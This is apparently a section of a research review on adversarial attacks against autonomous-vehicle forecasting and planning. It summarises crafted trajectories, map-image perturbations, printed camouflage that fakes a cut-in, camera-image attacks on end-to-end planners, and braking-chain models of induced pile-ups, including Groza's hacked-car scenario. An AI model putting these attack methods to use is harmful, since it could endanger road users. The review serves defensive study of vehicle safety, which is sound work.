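The paper's abstract reports that errors increased by more than 50% for the general measures and 37% for the weighted ones. The average errors in the table rose by more, 70% to 85% and 40% to 53% respectively. When Cao and colleagues ran the 2022 method of Zhang and colleagues with realistic vehicle limits, it raised AgentFormer's error only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. Their own attack was also much weaker when it had to leave the adversary vehicle's current position and motion unchanged, with an error of 2.23 metres.

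The paper treats the adversary vehicle's own forecast and the forecasts of other road users as separate attack goals and scores them separately. The adversary vehicle's own forecast was easier to corrupt, as expected, because A's history feeds into it directly. For the other road users, the average error under attack was 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 metres with Trajectron++. The paper gives no separate figure for these road users without an attack, but their errors under attack are about 11% and 5% higher than the two models' overall errors with a map. Each figure is an average over everyone else in the scene, so it could hide a large error for one vehicle. To make C expect B to brake, an adversary would need to push B's forecast towards that specific future, whereas this attack only tried to make forecasts wrong in general.

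Cao and colleagues suggest that AgentFormer's direct links between vehicles make it more vulnerable. The adversary vehicle's own forecast moved further with AgentFormer, but the results for other road users are mixed. Their average error rose less with Trajectron++, but their miss rate rose more, from 35% to 43%, compared with 28% to 30% for AgentFormer.

Tests on newer models are inconclusive. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked three of them using recordings from German roundabouts. The error of ADAPT, which forecasts all vehicles jointly, rose by about a third. The errors of AutoBot, also a joint model, and Wayformer, which forecasts vehicles separately, grew more than sixfold. However, each of those two errors stayed almost the same whether the attack could move positions by 25 centimetres or by a metre, and whichever model the attack was designed for. Something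 else about the altered data, such as the smoothing applied to it, may therefore have caused much of the increase.

Cao and colleagues also connected the forecasts to two planners and ran them in 150 scenes. One planner follows simple rules and stays in the middle of its lane. The other samples many paths and can leave the lane to avoid an obstacle. When each followed a single six-second plan, the rule-based planner collided in 26 scenes, and the sampling planner collided in 10 and left the road in 43. When they made a new plan every half second, the rule-based planner collided in 12 scenes, and the sampling planner collided in 7 and left the road in 23. In one case, the false forecast made the car stop, and the vehicle behind hit it.

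In that last case, the vehicle behind could not brake because the other vehicles were replaying their recorded paths, so it is not clear evidence of a chain reaction, though it looks like the start of one. Cao and colleagues call the half-second version closed-loop because the tested car keeps replanning, but this report uses the term only for simulations where the other vehicles react too. Cao and colleagues also don't report how often the planners crashed without an attack, or how many crashes came from a false forecast of a bystander rather than of the adversary vehicle.

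As a defence, Cao, Xiao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer on crafted trajectories, a method called adversarial training. The error under attack fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. The paper reports a 54% gain in robustness, which matches the share of the attack's added error that the retraining removed (0.85 of 1.56 metres). But *Supplementary Material* also reports that the error without any attack rose from 1.83 to 2.38 metres. This is a serious drawback, because almost all driving takes place without an adversary.

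### How much models use the surrounding traffic

An adversary can distort B's forecast this way only if the model actually takes B's neighbours into account. Saadatnejad and colleagues examined this in six models of pedestrian movement designed to represent social behaviour. They shifted one person's past positions by up to 20 centimetres and checked whether the model then forecast a collision, which real pedestrians almost always avoid. The share of scenes with a forecast collision rose from 7–16% to 59–90%, with average shifts of only 3 to 11 centimetres.

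The models had still learned some collision avoidance. In one example, the researchers' program searched for a collision, assuming that the other pedestrians' predicted paths would stay fixed. It failed because the model moved those paths out of the way.

Makansi and colleagues measured how much each neighbour contributes to accuracy. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. If $v(S)$ is the forecasting error when the model receives only the inputs in the set $S$, and there are $m$ inputs in total, the contribution of input $j$ is

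$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

It is the average change in error from adding $j$, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. A negative value means that $j$ improves the forecast.

On nuScenes, the neighbours' contribution was close to zero, and a random vehicle inserted into the scene scored about the same as a real neighbour. Removing all neighbours did not change Trajectron++'s error of 0.49 metres. On recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly respond to each other, removing the neighbours raised the same model's error by 36%. The model can therefore learn interaction, but nuScenes probably contains too little of it. This fits the small effect on other road users that Cao and colleagues found, and the traffic-density test by Tan and colleagues, in which removing most of the traffic made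 little difference.

A neighbour can influence forecasts and still score about zero for its contribution to accuracy, if it improves half of them and worsens the other half. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found this pattern in newer models. They calculated a Shapley value for every surrounding road user, and called those that improved the forecast "super agents" and those that made it worse "confounding agents". They then ran each model with everyone present, with only the super agents, and with only the vehicles being forecast. The table shows the average displacement error of the best forecast, in metres.

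| Model and dataset | Everyone | Only super agents | Nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop, Waymo (joint forecasts for pairs) | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

On nuScenes, the confounding agents cancelled out about half of the benefit from the super agents (59% for QEANet and 46% for LAformer). MTR and EDA lost almost nothing by including every agent, although Jost and colleagues present the problem as a general flaw. These two models clearly depend on other vehicles, since their errors rose by a quarter or more when the surrounding traffic was missing. Some of the super agents' advantage also comes from the method, because the researchers picked them after seeing what really happened. Even a neighbour with a purely random influence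 would be counted as helpful in the scenes where it happened to help. A car on the road can't use this method to decide which neighbours to ignore, because it doesn't yet know what will happen.

### Real dependence or coincidence

If B's driver would slow down when A drifts closer, the forecast for B should depend on A. But a model can also learn a link that exists only in its training data. For example, two cars may slow down together because the traffic light ahead has turned red, and the model may treat one car's braking as the cause of the other's.

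*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun et al., 2022) looked for such false links in models trained on Waymo's recordings. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might be influencing the self-driving car. Road users marked by at least one person counted as relevant, and they made up 13% of all road users on average. The researchers then deleted all the others and forecast the car's path again. The average error hardly changed, rising from 0.376 to 0.395 metres for MultiPath++, but errors in individual scenes moved in both directions, and the forecast improved in 43% of scenes. The typical change in a single scene, up or down, was 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. In a few scenes the change was more than a metre, and the largest was about eight metres.

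In some of these scenes, the forecast path no longer followed the road after the irrelevant vehicles were removed. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models were partly using other vehicles to locate the road, even though the models also had a map. A joint version of one model was more sensitive (34.5%) than the version that made separate forecasts (26.6%).

Which neighbours matter to a forecast also depends on chance in training. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting values. Each trained model gave consistent results across repeated runs, but the set of helpful neighbours differed between the five models almost as much as if it had been chosen at random. A true dependence between two drivers should not change with the starting values. In MTR, road users that people had marked as relevant were only slightly more likely than others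 to improve the forecast.

The labels can leave out chain reactions, because Roelofs and colleagues did not expect the labellers to trace influence through a third vehicle. If the self-driving car was at the back of a queue, they only had to mark the car directly ahead, even though the first car's braking would eventually affect the self-driving car. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) therefore used simulated pedestrians, because a simulation can run the same scene again with one person missing. The difference between the two runs gives that person's true influence. Forecasting models estimated influence almost correctly for people who had none, but their errors were roughly ten times as large for people who had some. They usually underestimated it, especially when it passed through a third person. A car with such a model may therefore miss a chain reaction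 even when nobody has tampered with its forecasts.

Recorded traffic can't provide this comparison, because it shows only what happened with everyone present. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that working out what would have happened otherwise generally requires assumptions about causes as well as observations. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds that the problem remains when a model takes the car's own planned action as an input.

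Whether a link is real determines what a developer can do about it. Removing a false link does not reduce accuracy, and it removes one way an adversary might disturb B's forecast from a position where no driver would pay attention to A. Removing a real link leaves the car unable to foresee that B will make room for a merging vehicle. But a real link can still be far too sensitive. B's driver may well respond to a car moving into the lane, but is unlikely to respond to a shift of five centimetres. In that case the developer needs to keep the link and make the forecast less sensitive to small changes in A's path.

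Attempts to remove only the false links have had limited success. Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users during training, which reduced one model's sensitivity to irrelevant vehicles from 25% to 22% and made it more accurate. Jost and colleagues added a filter that limits how much information about the surrounding traffic reaches the forecast. Sensitivity to irrelevant road users fell from 12.7% to 11.6% in MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% in EDA. But the influence of relevant road users also fell, from 61.7% to 58.1% in MTR and from 72.7% to 65.6% in EDA. The filter did not make the models better at distinguishing the two groups.

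## How a planner turns a false forecast into an unsafe move

C's false forecast of A can cause harm only if C's planner acts on it. The same forecast could make one car brake, make another accelerate, and have no effect on a third, because planners consider different moves and weigh risks differently.

### Choosing the path with the lowest cost

A common type of planner generates a set of candidate paths, calculates a cost for each, and follows the cheapest. Part of the cost belongs to the manoeuvre itself, such as the discomfort of hard braking. The rest comes from possible collisions, which the planner works out from the forecasts. If the forecasting model gives several futures $k$ with probabilities $p_k$, the expected cost of candidate $a$ is

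$$J(a) = c(a) + \sum_k p_k\,C(a,k)$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the manoeuvre and $C(a,k)$ is the cost of any collision on path $a$ in future $k$. Engineers set these costs by hand or have software learn them from recorded human driving.

A planner can choose only from the candidate trajectories it generates. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed, which generates 15. It combines five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: the middle of the lane, a metre to the left and a metre to the right. It assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity, simulates each candidate, and scores the results on collisions, progress, comfort and similar measures. None of the 15 is a lane change, so a false forecast can make this planner slow down, speed up or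 shift by a metre, but not change lanes.

Such a short list works badly in difficult traffic. When Distelzweig and colleagues added candidates that move into other lanes, the score on 80 hard scenes rose from about 42 to 64 out of 100. The extra moves probably also give a false forecast more ways to cause harm. In tests by Cao and colleagues, for example, the planner that could leave its lane often ran off the road.

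Some planners treat forecasts as limits instead of costs. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) describes a version in which the planner minimises a cost but must also keep clear of the other vehicles' forecast paths. Many such planners use only the most probable future for each vehicle and rely on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that A stays in its lane and a 45% chance that it cuts in. Such a planner ignores the cut-in. If an adversary shifts the probabilities by just over five percentage points, the cut-in becomes the only future the planner considers.

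### False threats and false gaps

A false forecast can mislead a planner in two ways. It can show a conflict that won't happen (a false threat), so the car takes needless evasive action. It can also show free space that another vehicle will occupy (a false gap), so the car may drive into that space or stay on a collision course.

The danger from a false threat depends mostly on what other traffic is nearby. Hard braking on an empty road is unpleasant, but it may cause a crash if a truck is close behind. A false gap can be dangerous with only two vehicles present, one of which is usually the adversary's. A false gap also seems easier to create. In the left-turn tests by Schumann and colleagues, drivable trajectories hid real collisions far more often than they produced false ones.

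One forecast can contain both errors. In the three-car case, the forecast that A will move between B and C creates a false threat in C's lane. It also makes A's own lane look free, because A is expected to leave it. If C moves towards that lane to avoid the threat, it may hit A, which is still there.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose C's planner assigns a penalty of 100 to a collision, 8 to hard braking, 12 to accelerating, 15 to leaving the lane and 0 to continuing as before. The true forecast gives a 0.02 chance of a collision with A if C continues, so continuing has an expected penalty of 2 and C continues. A's crafted trajectory then raises the forecast chance of a collision to 0.6.

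| Situation | Continue | Brake hard | Accelerate | Leave the lane | Cheapest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True forecast | 2 | 8 | 12 | 15 | Continue |
| False forecast | 60 | 8 | 12 | 15 | Brake hard |
| False forecast, vehicle close behind | 60 | 18 | 12 | 15 | Accelerate |
| False forecast, vehicles close behind and ahead | 60 | 18 | 22 | 15 | Leave the lane |

In the third row, a close follower adds a 0.1 chance of a rear-end collision if C brakes. This raises the cost of braking from 8 to 18, so accelerating now has the lowest cost. In the last row, a 0.1 chance of hitting the vehicle ahead raises the cost of accelerating to 22, so C leaves its lane. The same false forecast can therefore lead to any of the three reactions raised in Tan and colleagues' three-car case or produced in other studies, depending on the traffic around C.

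A much weaker corruption would also make C brake. The penalty for continuing is 100 times the forecast chance of a conflict, so C starts to brake as soon as that chance passes 0.08. The threshold rises to 0.12 with a vehicle close behind and to 0.15 with vehicles on both sides. C is therefore slightly harder to disturb in dense traffic, but its reaction is riskier there.

In the table, leaving the lane carries no risk of collision, which is true only if the forecast is right. Suppose C moves to A's side and the real chance of hitting A there is 0.5. The true expected cost of the move is then 65, although the planner calculates 15, and the cost of continuing would have been 2.

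The example also assumes that C's planner takes the vehicle behind into account. A planner that ignores that vehicle would brake in all three false-forecast cases, and some benchmarks do little to discourage this. The nuPlan benchmark, which *Closing the Loop* uses, counts collisions only when the tested car is at fault, so a car that stops for no reason and gets hit from behind may lose few or no points for the crash.

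### Stopping for a corrupted map

Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, connected Trajectron++ to a simple planner and altered the model's inputs. They used one nuScenes scene in which a self-driving car follows a car with a human driver. The planner looks for positions $s_t$ that bring the car as close as possible to its goal $g$:

$$\min_{s}\; \sum_{t} \lVert g - s_t \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with } \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert > \epsilon$$

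Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the forecast position of the car in front, and $\epsilon$ is the gap to keep. Two other limits keep the planner's own car on the road and cap how far it can move in one step.

The researchers then changed the map image that Trajectron++ uses alongside the vehicles' movements. For each pixel, they calculated whether raising or lowering its value would increase the forecast error, then shifted it in that direction by a fixed amount. The forecast error for the car in front rose from 1.97 to 26.52 metres. Its forecast positions bunched together as if it had almost stopped, and the planner could no longer move its own car forward without coming too close to them. The new plan slowed the planner's car from 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) to a standstill.

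Setting the latest recorded velocity to zero had the same effect. Gibson and colleagues had found that Trajectron++ and AgentFormer are both far more sensitive to the latest position and velocity than to any other input. Trajectron++ starts its forecast from those values, so an error in them affects every later step. This probably also explains why the attack by Cao and colleagues became much weaker when it could not change the adversary vehicle's current position and motion.

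The planner has no limit on braking, so it can plan to stop from full speed in one step. A real car braking at 8 m/s² would need 2.2 seconds and about 19 metres. Gibson and colleagues warn that a following vehicle could hit the stopped car, but they didn't include a following vehicle in their simulation.

The size of the map change is a bigger problem. Elsewhere in the paper, an "undetectable" change of 0.025 per pixel raised the error from 1.34 to 4.79 metres in one example. The change that stopped the car was 20 per pixel, 800 times as large and 20 times the range of values the researchers assumed for the image. A change that large would be easy to detect. The experiment shows how a badly wrong forecast can stop a car, but it doesn't show that a subtle change to the map would do so.

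### Camouflage that looks like a lane change

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker covers a vehicle with a fixed printed pattern. As a self-driving car approaches, its cameras see the pattern from a gradually changing angle, and the error in the vehicle's detected position grows from one image to the next. The tracker records this growing error as sideways movement, so the forecasting model predicts that the vehicle will cut in.

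To design the pattern, the researchers first searched for the direction and rate of false movement that would disturb the planned path most. They then adjusted the pattern on a computer model of the vehicle so that the detected box would drift that way over three images. The adversary needs either full access to the detector or a similar detector to practise on. Ju and colleagues say that the adversary doesn't need to know the later stages, although their own search for the most disruptive movement used them.

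They drew the pattern onto vehicles in nuScenes recordings and tested it with three camera-based detectors and two complete chains, each with a tracker, a forecasting model and a planner. In the two main groups of scenes, they used four-fifths to design the pattern and the rest to test it.

| Average over three detectors | Chain with Trajectron++ | Chain with HiVT |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the forecast path | 2.84 m | 3.02 m |
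| Closest distance between forecast and planned path | 1.67 m | 1.48 m |
| Strongest braking | 3.43 m/s² | 4.45 m/s² |
| Cases with hard braking | 55.3% | 62.2% |

The detected position had moved by an average of only 52 centimetres in the third image. The forecast extended that drift into the future and changed by about three metres.

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 87.5%. That figure represents seven successes in one group of eight scenes, where the researchers tested the pattern on the same scenes they had used to design it. "Hard braking" here means a deceleration of at least 3 m/s², which is firm but far below the 12 m/s² that Zhang and colleagues calculated for Apollo.

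Some of the braking may have had other causes. When Ju and colleagues dropped the part of the calculation that pushes the detected box sideways, the box moved only 12 centimetres, yet the planners still braked hard in 16% and 23% of cases. The paper doesn't report how often they braked hard with no pattern.

A related test shows that steady movement matters more than the size of the error. Removing the part of the calculation that makes the box drift evenly cut the final shift by a quarter, from 68 to 51 centimetres, but it cut the rate of hard braking much more, from 57.5% to 26.7% in one chain and from 65% to 41.7% in the other. A position error can look like the start of a lane change when it grows steadily rather than jumping about like noise.

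The false cut-in can also lead the planner to cancel an overtaking manoeuvre rather than brake. In one case, the self-driving car was about to overtake a vehicle that was preparing to turn right. The pattern made that vehicle appear to drift left, its forecast path came within five centimetres of the self-driving car's planned path, and the planner gave up overtaking. Ju and colleagues suggest that a driver could use this to stay ahead of self-driving cars. Giving up an overtaking manoeuvre is often safe, but it may not be if the car is already alongside the other vehicle or has traffic close behind. The paper describes this one case and doesn't measure how often it happens.

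The pattern hardly works on a detector it wasn't designed for. The largest final shift on such a detector was 13 centimetres, compared with 43 to 68 centimetres on the original detectors. The researchers didn't paint the pattern on a real car, and a system that also uses lidar would have a second measurement of the vehicle's position.

### Attacking the final choice

The adversary can also target the step that ranks the candidate paths. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four end-to-end planners that use camera images to score a fixed set of paths and follow the highest-scoring one. The three GTRS planners choose from sets of 4,096 to 16,384 paths. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, refines a smaller set before scoring it. None of the four has a separate safety check after choosing a path.

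In these planners, a safe path and a dangerous one can have almost equal scores. If the safe path scores 0.51 and the dangerous one 0.50, a change in the image that shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.01 switches the car to a completely different path.

A planner selects only the path with the top score, so the researchers couldn't tell from its choice which changes to the image bring a dangerous path closer to being selected. While computing the attack, they therefore replaced this selection with an average of all the paths, weighted by score. They adjusted the front camera's image to push the average forwards into traffic, sideways towards the edge of the road, or into sudden changes of speed. The planners still used the normal selection. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

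The researchers also designed a visible patch and digitally inserted it on the nearest vehicle in the image. The table shows the percentage of test scenes that ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Planner | Collisions, unaltered image | Collisions, altered image | Off the road, altered image | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 13.6 |
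| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 45.0 | 47.9 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 25.8 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but its results table lists that figure as the off-road rate for GTRS-DP. It also reports 100% success on all four planners, where success means any drop in the driving score. By that standard, a patch with a random pattern succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases across the full set of drives, though it barely changed collision rates for the three GTRS planners.

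The altered images had a much larger effect than the patch, but the adversary needs access to the car's camera feed to use them. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. The patch is closer to what an adversary could do on a street. It made DiffusionDrive collide about ten times as often but made little difference to GTRS-DP. The attack also transferred poorly, with almost no effect on planners of a different design and a limited effect among the GTRS planners.

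GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense score each path for collision risk and time to collision, but they estimate both with neural networks that use the same camera features as the rest of the planner. An altered image can therefore corrupt these scores along with the rest of the planner's output. A check that calculates distances from a separate sensor's data would not have this weakness.

This experiment shows that a planner's last step can turn a small error into a large change of direction, wherever the error comes from. It doesn't test a false forecast of one particular vehicle. It also measures only direct effects, because the test gives the planner's path to a simulated car while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded motion and can't react to the car.

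### How much planners depend on forecasts

In all these experiments, the researchers chose inputs to make the planner fail. Other researchers have studied how much planners use forecasts in ordinary driving, and some of their results suggest that planners use them surprisingly little.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners with their usual forecasts, with the other vehicles' true future movements, and with no forecasts. The scores below are out of 100 and come from 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

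| Planner | Usual forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 33.9 | 30.2 |

Perfect forecasts improved three of the planners by about a point and made the other two worse. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when given the true future but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast. DTPP learned its cost function together with its forecasts, so it may have adapted to their typical errors. PDM-Closed scored highest, even though its forecasts assume that everyone keeps a constant velocity.

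*Closing the Loop* reaches a similar conclusion with two other planners. More accurate forecasting models didn't always lead to better driving, and some models with up to 86% fewer parameters matched or outperformed the full versions. The consistency of a model's forecasts from one moment to the next also mattered. In contrast, *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) reports that its planner became less safe and less accurate when a simple motion model replaced its learned forecasts.

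False forecasts can still cause harm. Removing the forecasts lowered every score in the table, and PDM-Closed lost more than half of its points. Setting all forecast positions to zero may itself have caused part of the drop, because a planner may behave oddly with such an input. But the size of the drop suggests that most of these planners need at least a crude forecast.

The worked example shows why perfect forecasts may help a planner so little. C continues whenever the forecast chance of a conflict is below 0.08, so correcting an estimate from 0.02 to zero doesn't change its decision. A false estimate of 0.6, however, makes C brake. Ordinary forecasting errors often leave the decision unchanged, but an adversary looks for errors that change it. Testing a planner with perfect forecasts is therefore a poor way to learn how it responds to deliberately false ones.

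Simple forecasts don't remove the problem either. A forecast that assumes constant velocity ignores most of A's past, so a crafted trajectory has less effect on it, but it still depends on A's measured direction. At 15 m/s, a three-degree error in that direction moves the forecast position sideways by about three metres after four seconds, which is most of a lane's width.

### Changing the forecast inside the network

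*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the dependence more directly, in three models that don't necessarily output a forecast. One learned to copy recorded drivers, another learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), and the third, SMART, predicts the movements of many vehicles together.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read future positions from the numbers inside each network. Each probe estimates which square a vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later, on a grid of 64 squares that are each 12.5 metres wide and cover the surroundings. One set of probes predicted where surrounding vehicles would go, and another predicted where the car itself planned to go.

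They then changed the internal forecast of another vehicle. If $g_o$ is the list of numbers that represents the vehicle in an early layer, and $w^s$ is the direction that the probe associates with the chosen square at future time $s$, the altered list is

$$g_o' = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w^s$$

where $S$ is the set of future times and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network runs as usual, and a probe on a later layer shows whether the car's own plan has changed. In most tests, the researchers moved the other vehicle's forecast so that the car should change its plan, for example by placing it on the car's path. In the others, they corrected a forecast that had been wrong.

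The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the first model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for SMART, or just over 60% each time. The type of change made a large difference:

| Intended change in the plan | Copied drivers | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Higher speed | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Lower speed | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

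This breakdown seems to leave out the corrected forecasts, and the SMART figures add up to 34 of 50, although the paper elsewhere gives 33 of 51 for these tests. Both samples are small. The second and third models sped up in 24 of 34 cases, and acceleration is also one of the reactions in the three-car case. But in the examples Jeon and colleagues describe, the researchers made a vehicle ahead move away faster or one behind approach faster. They don't describe a car accelerating to close a gap before another vehicle can enter it.

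These results give better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of scores, because the researchers changed only the representation of the other vehicles and then looked at the plan. They also support the idea that an end-to-end system can be misled through a forecast that engineers never see. But Jeon and colleagues edited the network's internal numbers directly, while an adversary on the road would have to produce the same change through the sensors. The researchers also measured the effect in the decoded plan, not in how the car drove. The probes use squares 12.5 metres wide, so they can miss a sideways move of a whole lane.

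In almost 40% of cases, the plan didn't change as intended. The models also seem to rely on other vehicles partly for reasons that have little to do with avoiding them. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the surrounding traffic, the models left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, probably too late to avoid the crash. A false forecast that appears earlier and more clearly than a real threat normally does could therefore affect the plan more than these averages suggest, but nobody has tested this on these models.

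## How one vehicle's reaction endangers the vehicles around it

Suppose C brakes because of a false forecast of A, and a car called D is following C. D's sensors show C slowing down, and D correctly forecasts that C will stop. If D fails to stop in time, the crash is an indirect effect of C's mistake.

In one test by Cao and colleagues, a vehicle hit a misled car from behind, but the rear vehicle was replaying a recorded path and could not brake. Whether a vehicle that can brake would avoid the crash depends largely on its time headway $h$, which is the time it needs to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead, and its reaction time $r$, which is the delay before it starts braking in response.

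### The braking chain

Suppose C, D and the cars behind them all drive at speed $v$ with the same headway and reaction time. Vehicle $n$ brakes at a constant rate $b_n$ until it stops, which takes a distance of $v^2/2b_n$. Its follower starts a distance $vh$ further back, covers $vr$ before braking, and then needs $v^2/2b_{n+1}$ to stop. The gentlest braking that avoids a crash uses up exactly the available distance:

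$$vr + \frac{v^2}{2b_{n+1}} = vh + \frac{v^2}{2b_n}$$

Dividing by $v^2/2$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{b_{n+1}} = \frac{1}{b_n} + \frac{2(h-r)}{v}$$

Each follower can brake more gently than the vehicle ahead if the headway $h$ is longer than the reaction time $r$, but must brake harder if it is shorter. The formula also requires $2h$ to be greater than $r$. Under this condition, the follower is still moving when the vehicle ahead stops, so the gap is smallest when the follower stops. If the reaction time is longer than $2h$, the two could collide while both are moving, and the follower would need to brake even harder than the formula shows.

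The table uses a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. C brakes at 4 m/s², within the range of average peak braking that Ju and colleagues' camouflage caused.

| Vehicle | Braking needed, headway 0.8 s | Braking needed, headway 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| C, the misled car | 4.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| First follower (D) | 4.6 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| Second follower | 5.4 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
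| Third follower | 6.5 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| Fourth follower | 8.2 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

With the short headway, the fourth follower must brake almost as hard as a car can on a dry road. A fifth would need to brake at 11.1 m/s² and would almost certainly crash into the fourth. C and the three cars directly behind it would not be damaged.

Brill published this idea in 1972, in *A Car-Following Model Relating Reaction Times and Temporal Headways to Accident Frequency*. In Brill's version, every driver has a different reaction time $r_i$ and headway $h_i$, and only the running total of the differences matters. If $b_0$ is the first vehicle's braking and $b_{\max}$ the hardest possible braking, the first crash happens at the follower $n$ for whom

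$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - h_i) > \frac{v\,(b_{\max}-b_0)}{2\,b_0\,b_{\max}}$$

The right-hand side is a time allowance shared by the whole line. In the example, with a braking limit of 8 m/s², it is 1.56 seconds. Each follower with a headway of 0.8 seconds uses 0.4 seconds of it, so the fourth brings the total to 1.6 seconds and cannot stop in time. If C brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the allowance falls to 0.52 seconds, and even the second follower cannot stop in time. Halving the speed halves the allowance, so fewer followers with the same headways can stop in time, although a crash at the lower speed is less severe.

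One driver who reacts late can use up most of the safety margin for everyone behind. In *Car Following, Driver Distraction, and Capacity-Reducing Crashes on Congested Freeways*, Davis, Hourdos and Chatterjee describe a driver who looked down to adjust a radio just before the car ahead began to brake harder. The driver took 2.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 3.3 m/s², compared with 1.8 m/s² for the car ahead. The driver avoided a crash but left the next driver back with less room to stop.

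### How well the model fits real traffic

*Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021) reports a test of Brill's condition, adapted to allow for different speeds. The test used film of 51 "stopping waves" in one lane of a Minneapolis freeway. In a stopping wave, braking travels backwards through traffic. In 35 waves everyone stopped safely, in 11 a driver swerved out of the lane to avoid a crash, and in 5 there was a crash.

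The condition correctly indicated no crash in all 35 safe waves and a crash in three of the five waves that had one. In all 11 waves where a driver swerved, it indicated that staying in the lane would have led to a crash. It missed two real crashes, one in which a driver suddenly changed lanes into slower traffic and one in which the driver never braked. These results support the model well, but they come from only one stretch of road. The researchers also measured the reaction times and gaps from the same film, so the test shows that the formula explains such crashes, not that it could have predicted them.

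The model simplifies by assuming that every driver brakes at a constant rate to a full stop and responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. A driver who can see brake lights two cars further on may start braking earlier. A fixed reaction time is also a simplification, because Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) found in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* that drivers' braking in real rear-end emergencies depends on how the situation develops.

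The filmed drivers also reacted faster when they followed more closely. Their average reaction time was about 0.18 seconds plus 95% of their headway. At a headway of 0.8 seconds, their average reaction time would be 0.94 seconds instead of the 1.2 in the table, and the demand would not exceed 8 m/s² until the twelfth follower. At 1.5 seconds, it would be 1.6 seconds, and the demand would slowly rise instead of falling. The second column of the table is therefore right only if drivers stay alert when they have more room. Individual drivers varied by about half a second around these averages, so where a chain ends depends heavily on chance.

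### Groza's deliberate pile-ups

Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, calculated how an adversary could enlarge a chain collision. The adversary has hacked the cars' electronics and can make speedometers read too low, so that people drive faster than they think, or delay the brake lights, so that the driver behind reacts late. For a gap of $G$ metres, the number of cars that crash is at most

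$$\lambda < \frac{v^2/(2b_{\max})}{G - vr}$$

with $b_{\max}$ about 6.9 m/s². At 90 km/h, with two-second gaps and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the formula gives three crashed cars. If everyone unknowingly drives 15% faster and brake lights add 0.2 seconds to each reaction, it gives 53, and Groza's simulation produced the same number. As the gap shrinks towards the distance a car covers before braking, the number grows without limit, which Groza calls the infinite collision bound.

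This formula describes the braking chain when the first car stops instantly, as if it had hit a wall. This assumption makes the number infinite. When headway and reaction time are equal, the recurrence shows that every follower must brake as hard as C, and if C brakes at 4 m/s², no car has to crash. Groza's numbers therefore overstate the danger from a misled car that brakes at an ordinary rate. Every car in the simulation is also manipulated in the same way, so most of these crashes are direct effects of the manipulation rather than part of a cascade.

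Groza also calculated that an adversary who controls one car in four on a busy lane could gather almost 50 of the hacked cars into a single line by making small speed changes over an hour. This calculation is more relevant to a chain that starts with one car, because bunching shortens the gaps between cars before anything has gone wrong, so a later mistake by one car could affect more of the others. Groza did not test any of this on a road.

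### Small disturbances and string stability

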